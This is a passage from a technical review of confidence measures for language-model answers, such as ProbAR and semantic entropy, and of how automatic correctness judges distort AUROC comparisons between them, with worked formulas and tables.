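The design of the next-word test favours ProbAR. When the researchers swapped in an unrelated passage, the generator's entropy depended only on the passage it had read, so entropy could not reveal the swap. The classifier might detect it, because it compared the word with the original passage. The classifier did badly in the small hand-labelled check described earlier, but it may have done better on the other passages.

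These comparisons also use an unusual version of semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz divided each value by the maximum possible for the number of clusters found, because the raw values had given misleading AUROCs. After this division, ten samples split evenly between two meanings get the same uncertainty score as ten samples with ten different meanings, although their raw entropies are 0.69 and 2.30. Anyone repeating the comparison should include the raw version too.

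### Replacing the automatic parts with people

For the 50 passage questions with hand-labelled samples, Ilia and Aziz also labelled which samples meant the same thing and whether the greedy answer was correct. With human labels throughout, ProbAR beat semantic entropy by a wide margin for every generator. ProbAR with the automatic classifier also beat semantic entropy with human clusters. Better clustering would therefore not have put semantic entropy ahead on these questions, though the classifier had some advantage because they had chosen it on the same 50. When GPT-3.5 rather than people marked the greedy answers, the scores of the best measures fell the most, which the next section examines.

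### How many samples, and which one to show

Ilia and Aziz recalculated ProbAR from smaller random subsets of the ten samples. AUROC rose with the number of samples, but five or more samples gave results reasonably close to those for all ten. The experiment stopped at ten, so it doesn't show whether 20 or 40 would do better.

The next table compares the precision of showing the user a random accepted sample with that of showing the greedy answer. It also gives the share of all samples that people judged adequate, which is the precision a random pick would have without filtering.

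| Generator | Greedy answer | Any random sample | Random accepted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| OPT-13B | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| OPT-30B | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Using the classifier gave much better answers than taking a random sample, but greedy answers were already much better than random samples, so the classifier improved little on them. With 50 questions, the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 amounts to one or two answers.

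The columns also cover different numbers of questions, because the system abstained when the classifier rejected all ten samples, while greedy decoding always answered. With OPT-2.7B, greedy decoding answered 30 of 50 questions correctly. A system with a precision of 0.63 would have to answer at least 48 questions to get as many right. With OPT-30B, the system would have to answer at least 46 to match greedy decoding. A fairer test would compare the two methods on the same questions.

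An untested alternative is to keep the greedy answer when the classifier accepts it and use the samples only when it doesn't. If the classifier is as accurate on OPT-30B's greedy answers as on its samples, it would accept about 63% of the greedy answers, and 86% of those accepted would be correct.

### Classifier error on one prompt

The earlier formula for the pass rate also gives the expected score for a single prompt. If the classifier's error rates on OPT-30B hold for that prompt (a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.72), its expected ProbAR is 0.28 + 0.52θ, where θ is its true share of adequate answers. The expected score therefore ranges from 0.28, when every answer is inadequate, to 0.80, when every answer is adequate, which makes thresholds hard to interpret. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true share of 0.42. A threshold of 0.9 would reject most prompts whose answers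 are all adequate, since the classifier has only a 38% chance of accepting nine or more out of ten adequate answers.

If the error rates are the same for every prompt, this bias does not change the expected order of the prompts, because the expected score always rises with the true share. AUROC depends only on the order. The classifier's errors still do harm because they shrink the gaps between prompts' expected scores, so chance is more likely to reverse the order.

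If two prompts have true shares of adequate answers of 0.8 and 0.4, a perfect judge with ten samples per prompt ranks them correctly 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The classifier's expected scores are 0.70 and 0.49, and with ten samples it ranks them correctly 83% of the time. It would need about 40 samples per prompt to reach 97%. This supports Ilia and Aziz's guess that extra samples make ProbAR more robust to misclassification, but only if the classifier's mistakes are independent.

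Drawing more samples often won't correct the classifier's errors. Suppose every answer to the library question is adequate, and the generator answers "Green" 60% of the time, "Red" 20% and "Do you mean the first book?" 20%. If the classifier rejects "Green" because it misinterprets the passage, it will probably do so every time. ProbAR then approaches 0.4 instead of 1 as the number of samples grows. If the generator always gives the same answer, ProbAR is the classifier's judgement of that answer, usually 0 or 1, regardless of the number of samples.

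When error rates differ between prompts, the prompt with the lower true share can also have the higher expected ProbAR. Suppose the first prompt has a true share of 0.6 and the usual error rates, so its expected ProbAR is 0.59. The second has a true share of 0.3, but its wrong answers repeat a popular misconception, and the classifier accepts 70% of them. Its expected ProbAR is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.73, which wrongly places it above the first prompt, and sampling more answers makes this wrong ranking more likely.

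### The missing baseline

The Mistral models used as classifiers are much newer than OPT and probably contain knowledge that OPT lacks. A high AUROC for ProbAR may therefore come from Mistral's knowledge rather than from OPT's distribution of answers. The table shows which combinations Ilia and Aziz tested.

| | The generator is the judge | Another model is the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on the official answer | P(Adequate) | Not tested |
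| Score based on ten sampled answers | Not tested | ProbAR |

ProbAR and P(Adequate) differ in both the judge and the answers judged, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The most important missing test is to have Mistral judge whether the greedy answer is adequate and to use that judgement as the confidence score. This needs one call to the judge instead of ten, and no sampled answers.

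This baseline could be strong. The AUROC of a yes-or-no score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If Mistral is as accurate on greedy answers as on samples, its single verdict on the greedy answer would have an AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77 for each of the four generators on passage questions. ProbAR would have to exceed that to show that sampling adds anything. In the test with human labels, the baseline would be perfect by construction, because the human verdict on the greedy answer also defines whether it is correct. This makes the wide margin over semantic entropy in that test less impressive.

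Either ProbAR or a single verdict on the greedy answer could be the better confidence score. In the earlier example, ProbAR was 0.6 even though the greedy answer was Lyon, which a competent judge would reject. But a judge that wrongly rejects "Green" may accept "The book was green", so judging several wordings can reduce the effect of a mistake that depends on the wording. An evaluator can test which score works better by comparing ProbAR with the single verdict, and with the judge's probability for that verdict, on the same labelled answers.

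In a working system, where all that matters is catching errors, it is fine for the score to depend on the judge's knowledge. But if the judge has more knowledge than the generator, the developer should also consider using the judge to answer the question. A score that depends on the judge's knowledge also doesn't measure the generator's own uncertainty. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction by ranking AlignScore, which uses reference information, separately from uncertainty estimators. Its results also show why simple baselines are worth running. On two of its four tasks, the number of tokens in the output had an AUROC of about 0.7, while perplexity, a standard measure based on token probabilities, scored below 0.5.

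The self-assessment baseline has probably become stronger since OPT. In 2026, Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence measures on newer generators, using human labels of correctness. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 100 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, P(True), which they had earlier adapted into P(Adequate), had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy and 0.52 for plain entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, however, the best measure was the confidence stated in the model's text output, at 0.70. The study did not include ProbAR, so ProbAR's lead over self-assessment remains untested on these newer models.

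### When only one meaning is right

Semantic entropy has a sound basis when all correct answers to a question share one meaning. ProbAR is then the probability of the correct cluster, so it can't exceed the probability of the largest cluster. If no cluster has a probability above 0.4, at most 40% of the answers can be right. The evaluator can work this out without a judge, reference answers or knowing the correct answer.

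Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn this reasoning into a proof and add a result for the opposite case. Low entropy can't guarantee a correct answer, because the large cluster may be wrong. But a generator that is accurate on average can't be confidently wrong very often. If the entropy is below 0.325, the largest cluster has a probability of at least 0.9, so when that cluster is wrong, the correct answer has at most 0.1. The generator's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, is then at least −ln 0.1 = 2.3. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 and 80% of prompts have such low entropy. The share of those prompts with a wrong main answer is at most

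0.2 / (2.3 × 0.8) = 0.11

The guarantee weakens quickly as the generator gets worse. With an average loss of 0.5, the limit is 27%.

It also applies to the whole set of prompts, so it gives no protection on a batch chosen for common misconceptions. On such a batch, the average loss is high and the generator repeats the same mistake, as model F did. ProbAR can catch these errors if the judge labels the repeated answer inadequate. Another option is a probe, a small classifier applied to the generator's internal activations. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, far above semantic entropy, but only matched semantic entropy on standard question answering. Probes also need labelled answers from the right domain, since those trained on one dataset and tested on another scored between 0.39 and 0.66.

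For ordinary questions with one right answer, semantic entropy is therefore a reasonable choice, especially if the evaluator has no reliable judge.

### When several answers are right

When a question has several right answers, agreement no longer reliably indicates accuracy. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the generator's distribution over meanings can fix this, because the same distribution may match the true spread of answers perfectly for one question and be far from it for another. A measure needs other information to separate cases like models C and E in the date example, and ProbAR gets it from the judge. Because ProbAR relies on the judge for this, the missing baseline is necessary.

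To test the theory, the researchers estimated the distribution of right answers to a question by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key words. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. The researchers checked how often each measure, given two questions, assigned higher uncertainty to the one where the generator's distribution was further from the distribution of right answers. Chance would give a score of 0.5. Over six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treated as having one answer per question. It scored 0.57 to 0.67 on their version of AmbigQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on questions adapted from MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures tended to assign higher uncertainty where the generator's distribution was closer to the right one.

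These results do not show that semantic entropy is nearly useless for predicting adequacy, because the target is different. Distance from the target distribution is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p* ln(p*/p), where p* is the target and p is the generator's distribution. Consider two invented generators answering the Frozen question:

| Answers | Distance from target | ProbAR |
|---|---|---|
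| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Elsa 33.5%, Anna 16.5%, wrong names 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The generator that is always right is further from the truth, by Tomov and colleagues' measure, than the one that is wrong half the time. Someone who wants a single good answer would still prefer the generator that is always right. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.68 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions with human labels is more relevant to that purpose. This is above chance but lower than its AUROC of 0.76 for the same generator on TriviaQA.

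Two other studies found that agreement among samples can remain useful when a question has more than one correct answer. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), an answer counted as correct if it was right under any reading of the question. An answer's probability was a worse guide on ambiguous questions, but the number of times the answer recurred among the samples still gave better-calibrated confidence. In *MAQA* (2024), Yang, Yoo and Lee asked models to list every answer to questions such as who judged a talent show in its first season. Agreement among five responses had an average AUROC of 0.787 on single-answer questions and 0.781 on these lists. For entropy over the first token of each answer, the average AUROC fell from 0.664 to 0.612, though this was measured on a different set of models.

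The request for a full list probably explains why agreement worked so well. Two correct lists should contain the same names, so variation again suggests an error. If a user needs all the answers anyway, asking for a list may make agreement usable without an adequacy classifier. This approach doesn't help when nobody could list all the good answers, as with stories or advice.

Another approach is to estimate whether the question is ambiguous and give agreement less weight if it is. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and mixed their outputs according to the estimated probability of ambiguity. The table gives results for semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B's answers. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the system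 abstains at random and 1 if it ranks every wrong answer as less certain than every right one.

| | Semantic entropy alone | With true ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

The predicted labels helped more than the true ones, although the ambiguity predictor was often wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. The predictor used several uncertainty measures as inputs, so its labels probably carried other clues about errors too. The gain from knowing about ambiguity alone may be closer to that in the middle column. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same questions they reported results on, which tends to make the scores too high. An automatic scorer marked which answers were correct.

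Their method and ProbAR need different labels. Their method needs questions marked as ambiguous or not to train the ambiguity predictor, and answers marked right or wrong to train the error predictors. ProbAR needs an adequacy classifier and labelled answers to test it. None of these studies compared the two methods directly.

### Adequate but always the same

A generator that always gives the same good answer has a ProbAR of 1, so a high score doesn't show that the answers vary. This matters for story ideas, recommendations or synthetic data, but hardly matters for a factual question. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city. Each answer is adequate by itself, but repeating the same city doesn't meet the request for a random one.

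They measure the two properties separately. Validity is the probability that the generator gives to valid answers, which is the quantity ProbAR estimates. Diversity is

e^H / |V|

where H is the entropy over valid answers alone and |V| is the number of valid answers. If "What is a date?" has exactly five valid meanings, model C, which gives each equally often, has a validity of 1 and a diversity of e^1.61 / 5 = 1. Model D, which always says "a sweet fruit", also has a validity of 1, but its diversity is 1/5 = 0.2.

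An evaluator can distinguish these cases by considering semantic entropy together with ProbAR, as Ilia and Aziz suggest for prompts where entropy is high.

| | Low ProbAR | High ProbAR |
|---|---|---|
| Low semantic entropy | One wrong answer, repeated (model F) | One good answer, repeated (model D) |
| High semantic entropy | Many wrong answers (model E) | Many good answers (model C) |

Developers can't always get more variety by raising the temperature. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and found that they concentrated probability on a few good continuations, followed by a long tail of good and bad ones mixed together. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so ProbAR tends to fall as variety rises. Cutting off the tail removes good continuations as well as bad ones, and the losses multiply over a long answer. If a cut-off removes a tenth of the good continuations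 at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good answers (0.9²⁰) remain possible.

For open-ended tasks, where nobody knows how many valid answers exist, an evaluator can group the adequate samples by meaning and report e^H without dividing by |V|. This gives the effective number of different good answers, which is 5 for model C and 1 for model D. It can't exceed the number of samples, so a prompt such as "Name a random city" needs many more samples to measure variety than to estimate ProbAR.

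## Comparing confidence measures when a machine decides what is correct

A judge can affect a test of ProbAR in two ways. It labels the sampled answers from which ProbAR is calculated, and it may also label the official answers as correct or incorrect so that AUROC can be calculated. The second use affects every confidence measure, including those that don't need a judge themselves, such as semantic entropy. If the judge mislabels some official answers, the measure with the highest AUROC may not be the best.

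### How researchers decide which answers are correct

In 2026, Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They found that 61 of the papers used automatic methods to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those checked the automatic labels against people's judgements. The 61 appear to include seven papers whose judge Ilia and Aziz could not identify.

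Language models were the most common judges, used in 26 papers. Nineteen papers used word overlap with a reference answer, 14 used exact or approximate string matching, and 11 used similarity of meaning. Some papers used more than one method.

The same method can also give the same answer different labels in different papers. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words in that series and the share of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The surveyed papers use thresholds including 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so this answer would be correct in some papers and incorrect in others.

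### Seven measures under good and bad judges

To measure the effect on AUROC, Ilia and Aziz took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. Two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 7 and 0.5 billion, answered every question. People with access to the references labelled each greedy answer.

The researchers then calculated seven confidence measures:

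- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for length
- entropy over distinct strings
- semantic entropy
- semantic confidence, the share of ten samples that don't contradict the answer
- P(True), the probability that the generator assigns to its answer being true
- stated confidence, a number that the generator writes when asked

They ranked the measures by AUROC using the human labels, then repeated the ranking with labels from automatic judges. The judges ranged from exact matching and word overlap to two prompted language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini. They rated a judge good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7, medium if between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad if below 0.3.

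The table shows the measures that were best and worst by human labels in three of the twelve combinations of generator and question set. The last three columns are averages over the judges in each group.

| Generator and questions | Measure | Human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TriviaQA | Best: stated confidence | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
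| Llama-8B, TriviaQA | Worst: semantic confidence | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-7B, TriviaQA | Best: semantic confidence | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-7B, TriviaQA | Worst: string entropy | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Llama-8B, ambiguous AmbigQA | Best: P(True) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama-8B, ambiguous AmbigQA | Worst: string entropy | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

For Llama-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of stated confidence fell by 0.11 under good judges and by 0.22 under medium ones. For Qwen-7B, bad judges raised the AUROC of string entropy by 0.29. Under these judges, string entropy ranked near the top on average, although it was last by human labels, and the measure that was best by human labels ranked near the bottom.

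Over all twelve combinations, the best measure's AUROC was 0.20 higher than the worst measure's when human labels decided what was correct. The gap shrank to 0.16 with good judges. With bad judges, the measure that was worst by human labels scored 0.05 higher than the one that was best.

The best measures' scores may have fallen partly because of how those measures were identified. Chance probably raised the highest AUROC on 100 labels a little, so that measure's score will tend to fall under any other set of labels. This chance effect is too small to explain a rise from 0.67 to 0.96.

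### Errors unrelated to confidence

Judge errors do the least harm when they are unrelated to confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) works out the effect for this case. Let A be the true AUROC, PPV the share of the judge's acceptances that are right (its precision), and NPV the share of its rejections that are right. The paper calls PPV the true positive rate and NPV the true negative rate, but those terms usually mean sensitivity and specificity.

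The observed AUROC compares accepted answers with rejected ones. A pair of one accepted and one rejected answer can arise in three ways:

- Both verdicts are right, with probability PPV × NPV. The confidence measure ranks the accepted answer higher with probability A.
- Both verdicts are wrong, with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV). The accepted answer is really the incorrect one, so the measure ranks it higher with probability 1 − A.
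- One verdict is wrong. The two answers are then both correct or both incorrect, and the measure ranks the accepted one higher half the time.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1)

With a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.8, every measure's AUROC keeps 70% of its distance from 0.5. A true AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.79, and a true AUROC of 0.55 becomes 0.54. The best measures lose the most because they start furthest from 0.5, but the order of the measures stays the same on average as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) applies similar reasoning to training classifiers with unreliable labels, and shows that one can optimise the AUROC without knowing how often the labels are wrong.

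Real judges can shrink the scores more than this. In 2024, Ilia and Aziz compared three judges with human labels on 50 greedy answers from each of four OPT generators. One judge accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3, and the other two were prompted language models. All three used the references. The table pools the four generators, using counts reconstructed from the published rates, and gives the formula's results.

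| Judge | F1 | PPV | NPV | Distance from 0.5 kept | True 0.92 becomes | True 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 22B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 52% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 68% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

GPT-3.5 had the highest F1 for every generator, so the researchers used it in their main tests. Mistral 22B did better than word overlap (ROUGE-L) on three generators but worse on OPT-2.7B. All three judges had a PPV of about 0.9, and they differed mainly in their rejections. 42% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were adequate. F1 leaves out correct rejections, so it understates how much the judges differ for this purpose.

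The formula also helps explain why the scores of the best confidence measures fell the most when GPT-3.5 replaced people as the judge of the greedy answers. A good measure gives high confidence to a correct answer, so its score falls if the judge rejects that answer, whereas a poor measure may have given the answer low confidence anyway.

PPV and NPV depend on the generator's accuracy as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If half of the answers are correct, a confidence measure's observed AUROC is 71% as far from 0.5 as its true AUROC, so a true value of 0.92 becomes 0.80. If 95% are correct, most of the judge's rejections are mistakes. The distance from 0.5 then falls to 28% of its true value, and 0.92 becomes 0.62. An evaluator who moves to a stronger generator may therefore see every confidence measure score worse, even though neither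 the measures nor the judge has changed.

The ranking of the measures also becomes less reliable in practice, because chance can more easily reverse a small gap. If two measures have true AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.82, the observed gap is 0.07 with the 71% judge and 0.03 with the 28% judge.

### Errors that follow confidence

Judging errors unrelated to confidence could only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they could not have raised the AUROC of string entropy from 0.67 to 0.96. The bad judges must have made more errors that favoured string entropy, by rejecting correct answers it rated as low-confidence or accepting wrong answers it rated as high-confidence.

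The likely cause is wording. Exact matching accepts "Paris" but rejects "The capital of France is Paris". String entropy tends to be low when a generator replies with a bare name, because it repeats the same string, and high when it replies in sentences, because the wording varies. Both would then separate bare names from sentences, whether or not the answers are correct.

The next table shows how such a bias can reverse a ranking. It uses eight invented answers and a word-overlap judge that rejects every long answer. The length score is a crude confidence measure that gives short answers 1 and long answers 0.

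| Answers | Truth | Judge | Stated confidence | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short | Correct | Accepts | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 long | Correct | Rejects | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 short | Incorrect | Rejects | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 long | Incorrect | Rejects | 0.3 | 0 |

With the true labels, stated confidence has an AUROC of 1 and the length score has an AUROC of 0.5. With the judge's labels, there are 12 pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. Stated confidence ranks the accepted answer higher in 8 of them, for an AUROC of 0.67. The length score ranks it higher in 8 and ties in the other 4, for an AUROC of 0.83, counting each tie as half. The judge has a PPV of 1 and an NPV of 0.67, so the formula would have predicted 0.83 for stated confidence and 0.5 for the length score.

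Santilli and colleagues looked for this problem in real evaluations, using four question sets, four generators, eight confidence measures and seven kinds of judge. Several of the confidence measures depended on answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the clearest case, since each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. ROUGE-L has a similar bias. With "Paris" as the reference, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, below even the lenient threshold of 0.3, because only one of its six words matches.

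The researchers also tested answer length as a confidence measure. It was competitive when the judge used word overlap or compared numerical representations of the texts, but came last when the judge was a language model. To find out which judges' labels to believe, they had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judges that agreed most with people were a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts for factual consistency.

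A version of ROUGE-L that measures only the share of the reference's words found in the answer came next. It does not penalise long answers, but it would count "Lyon, Marseille or Paris" as correct if the reference were "Paris".

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much changing the judge can alter a published comparison. It evaluates six confidence measures, first against labels from ROUGE-L and then against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROCs for answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to real Google queries. EigenScore, effective rank and LogDet are calculated from the generator's internal activations.

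| Measure | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LogDet | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first, and perplexity fell from third to fifth. Errors unrelated to confidence can't explain both changes, because the two measures started almost level and should have ended almost level. The paper gives the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the fall is 31%.

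The GPT-4o-mini labels contain errors too. On 200 answers labelled by people, they had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for ROUGE-L. These included many answers that the two methods labelled differently, so both scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple length-based scores often rival complex measures, and treats length as a useful sign of error. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that length came last under language-model judges. Some generators may produce longer answers when they get a question wrong, and length would then be a real signal. An evaluator can tell a real signal from a shared bias by checking whether length still predicts correctness when people label the answers.

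Length is one possible shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest another, rare words, which can both lower the generator's confidence and reduce the overlap with the reference.

### Why F1 is a rough guide

A judge with a good F1 can still produce a wrong ranking, because F1 counts the judge's mistakes without showing which answers they affect. Suppose a second judge labels the eight answers in the example above. It also rejects two correct answers, one short and one long, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as the first judge's. Its labels give stated confidence an AUROC of 0.83 and the length score an AUROC of 0.5. These are exactly the values the formula predicts, so the ranking is right.

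The effect of a mistake on AUROC depends on the confidence that the measure gave to the answer:

| Judge's mistake | Measure gave high confidence | Measure gave low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct answer | Lowers AUROC | Raises AUROC |
| Accepts an incorrect answer | Raises AUROC | Lowers AUROC |

The same mistake can therefore help one measure and hurt another. Ilia and Aziz (2026) plotted the mistakes of the three best judges of Llama-8B's TriviaQA answers against the confidence from each measure. The judges had similar F1 scores, but ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 seemed to penalize stated confidence more than the two language models did, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalize the probability of the whole answer more. These are readings of scatter plots of at most 100 answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but give only a rough idea of its size.

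The researchers also compared each judge's F1 with how closely its ranking of the seven measures matched the ranking from human labels. They measured the match with a similarity score that gives more weight to the top ranks. Judges with nearly equal F1 often differed considerably in how well they matched the human ranking, even when their F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9. The results were similar with a score that weights all ranks equally.

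F1 is still useful for ruling out bad judges. In the table of seven measures, good judges generally distorted the comparison much less than bad ones. But an evaluator can't assume that a judge with an F1 score of 0.88 will rank confidence measures better than one with a score of 0.84.

### Using several judges

Researchers can also make a favoured measure look better, perhaps unintentionally, through their choice of judge. To test how large this effect could be, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, picked the judge and settings that made each measure look best. They then counted how often the measure ranked among the top three and compared this with its rank under an average of several language-model judges.

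| Measure | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Their remedy is to calculate AUROC separately with each of several judges that differ in model and prompt, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimated AUROC reached 0.04, so the estimate could be off by 0.08. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain.

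An evaluator who averages the AUROCs from different judges can publish the individual values next to the mean, showing how much the result depends on the judge. Calculating one AUROC from a majority vote may use more accurate labels but hides that variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest using disagreement among judges to find faulty questions. Ambiguous questions cause disagreement too, so dropping every disputed question may remove the cases on which confidence measures differ most.

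Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting a good answer that is missing from the references. One test by Ielanskyi and colleagues shows how serious this can be. The generators had to write text that met stated constraints, which a program could check exactly, and a valid text could have a completely different meaning from the reference. Judges with the usual question-answering prompt failed to reproduce the correct ranking of confidence measures. Only the largest models with an adapted prompt came closer.

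For some tasks, a program can label answers without a judge, for example by running tests on generated code. This avoids the judge's errors, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different confidence measures did well on different tasks, so the best measure for code may not be the best for questions about a passage.

### When the score and the label share mistakes

The risk is greatest when similar classifiers supply both the confidence score and the correctness label. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and the confidence score is a yes-or-no verdict that is right on 80% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. Its true AUROC is 0.80. A second classifier, equally accurate, labels the answers. The observed AUROC depends on how many mistakes they have in common:

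| Mistakes in common | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.80 |
| All | 1.00 |

In the last row, the AUROC would be 1 even if both classifiers were wrong about most of the answers, because it measures only their agreement. In the second row, the observed AUROC happens to match the true value of 0.80. But another measure with the same true AUROC would score only 0.68 if it shared mistakes with the label only as often as expected by chance, so it would wrongly appear worse.

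ProbAR is exposed to this problem. In their 2024 tests on passage questions, Ilia and Aziz used Mistral 12B to judge the samples and GPT-3.5 to label the greedy answer. Both language models were asked whether an answer was plausible given the passage, though they came from different developers and only GPT-3.5 saw the references. If both wrongly rejected "Do you mean the one from the Mystery section?", ProbAR would be low and the label would be "incorrect", so the shared mistake would count as a success for ProbAR.

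The risk may have been higher on AmbigQA, where both prompts instructed the model to rely on its training data. If two models had learned the same false information, one could mark the other's wrong answer as correct, although the reference answers made this somewhat less likely for GPT-3.5.

On the 50 hand-labelled passage questions, ProbAR was among the measures whose scores fell the most when GPT-3.5 supplied the labels, so any benefit it got from shared mistakes was smaller than the loss from ordinary errors. There is no such check for the larger tests, including AmbigQA.

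Other measures can also share mistakes with the label. In the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B generated answers, supplied P(True) and stated confidence for its own answers, and was one of the judges. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model as both the source of a measure and the judge could inflate the measure's score, though they expect the effect to be limited if the judge rarely errs. They also trained probes on labels from either ROUGE-L or a language model. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels can learn to predict ROUGE-L's mistakes, which would raise its score on a test that also uses ROUGE-L labels.

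The safest remedy is to have people label the official answers. If that costs too much, the judge should come from a different developer than the model behind the confidence score, and it should see the reference answers. The evaluator should also count shared mistakes on a hand-labelled sample. If the score's classifier and the judge each misjudge 20 of 100 answers, they would both misjudge the same four by chance, on average. Twelve shared mistakes would be a clear warning that their errors are related.

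### Checking the judge within the comparison

Ilia and Aziz conclude that testing a judge's accuracy is not enough, and that evaluators should test whether it gives the right comparison of confidence measures. A practical version of their advice has four steps:

1. Have people label a random sample of official answers from each generator and question set.
2. Calculate every measure's AUROC on that sample, first with the human labels and then with the judge's.
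3. Compare the two rankings, and look at the confidence each measure gave to the answers that the judge mislabelled.
4. Use the judge on the larger set only for comparisons on which the two sets of labels agree.

The formula for unrelated errors provides an extra check at the second step, because if it holds, every measure should keep about the same fraction of its distance from 0.5. For Llama-8B on TriviaQA, the best, middle and worst measures kept 74%, 88% and 63% of that distance under good judges, and 55%, 108% and 95% under bad ones. The spread under good judges could be chance with so few answers, but a figure above 100% under any judge suggests that the judge's errors may vary with confidence.

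The check covers only the measures in the comparison. A measure added later needs its own check, because the judge's errors may correlate with its scores even though they didn't correlate with the others'. The evaluator can do this without new human labels by calculating the new measure on the answers already labelled.

The number of human labels limits how small a difference the check can confirm. With 100 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. This sample is large enough to show that stated confidence, at 0.92, is better than semantic confidence, at 0.69, but too small to confirm the judge's ranking of two measures at 0.82 and 0.79. Resampling the questions, as described earlier for error rates, shows which differences are large enough to trust.

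The same limit applies to the 2026 study, which had about 100 labels for each combination of generator and questions. Some of the movement in its rankings must be due to chance, especially among measures with similar scores. The main pattern persisted in several checks. Ilia and Aziz found similar results when a second person labelled two of the twelve sets and when they resampled the questions. On TriviaQA, they also found that the better measures declined more when they replaced AUROC with the error rate at a fixed coverage, or the coverage at a fixed error rate.

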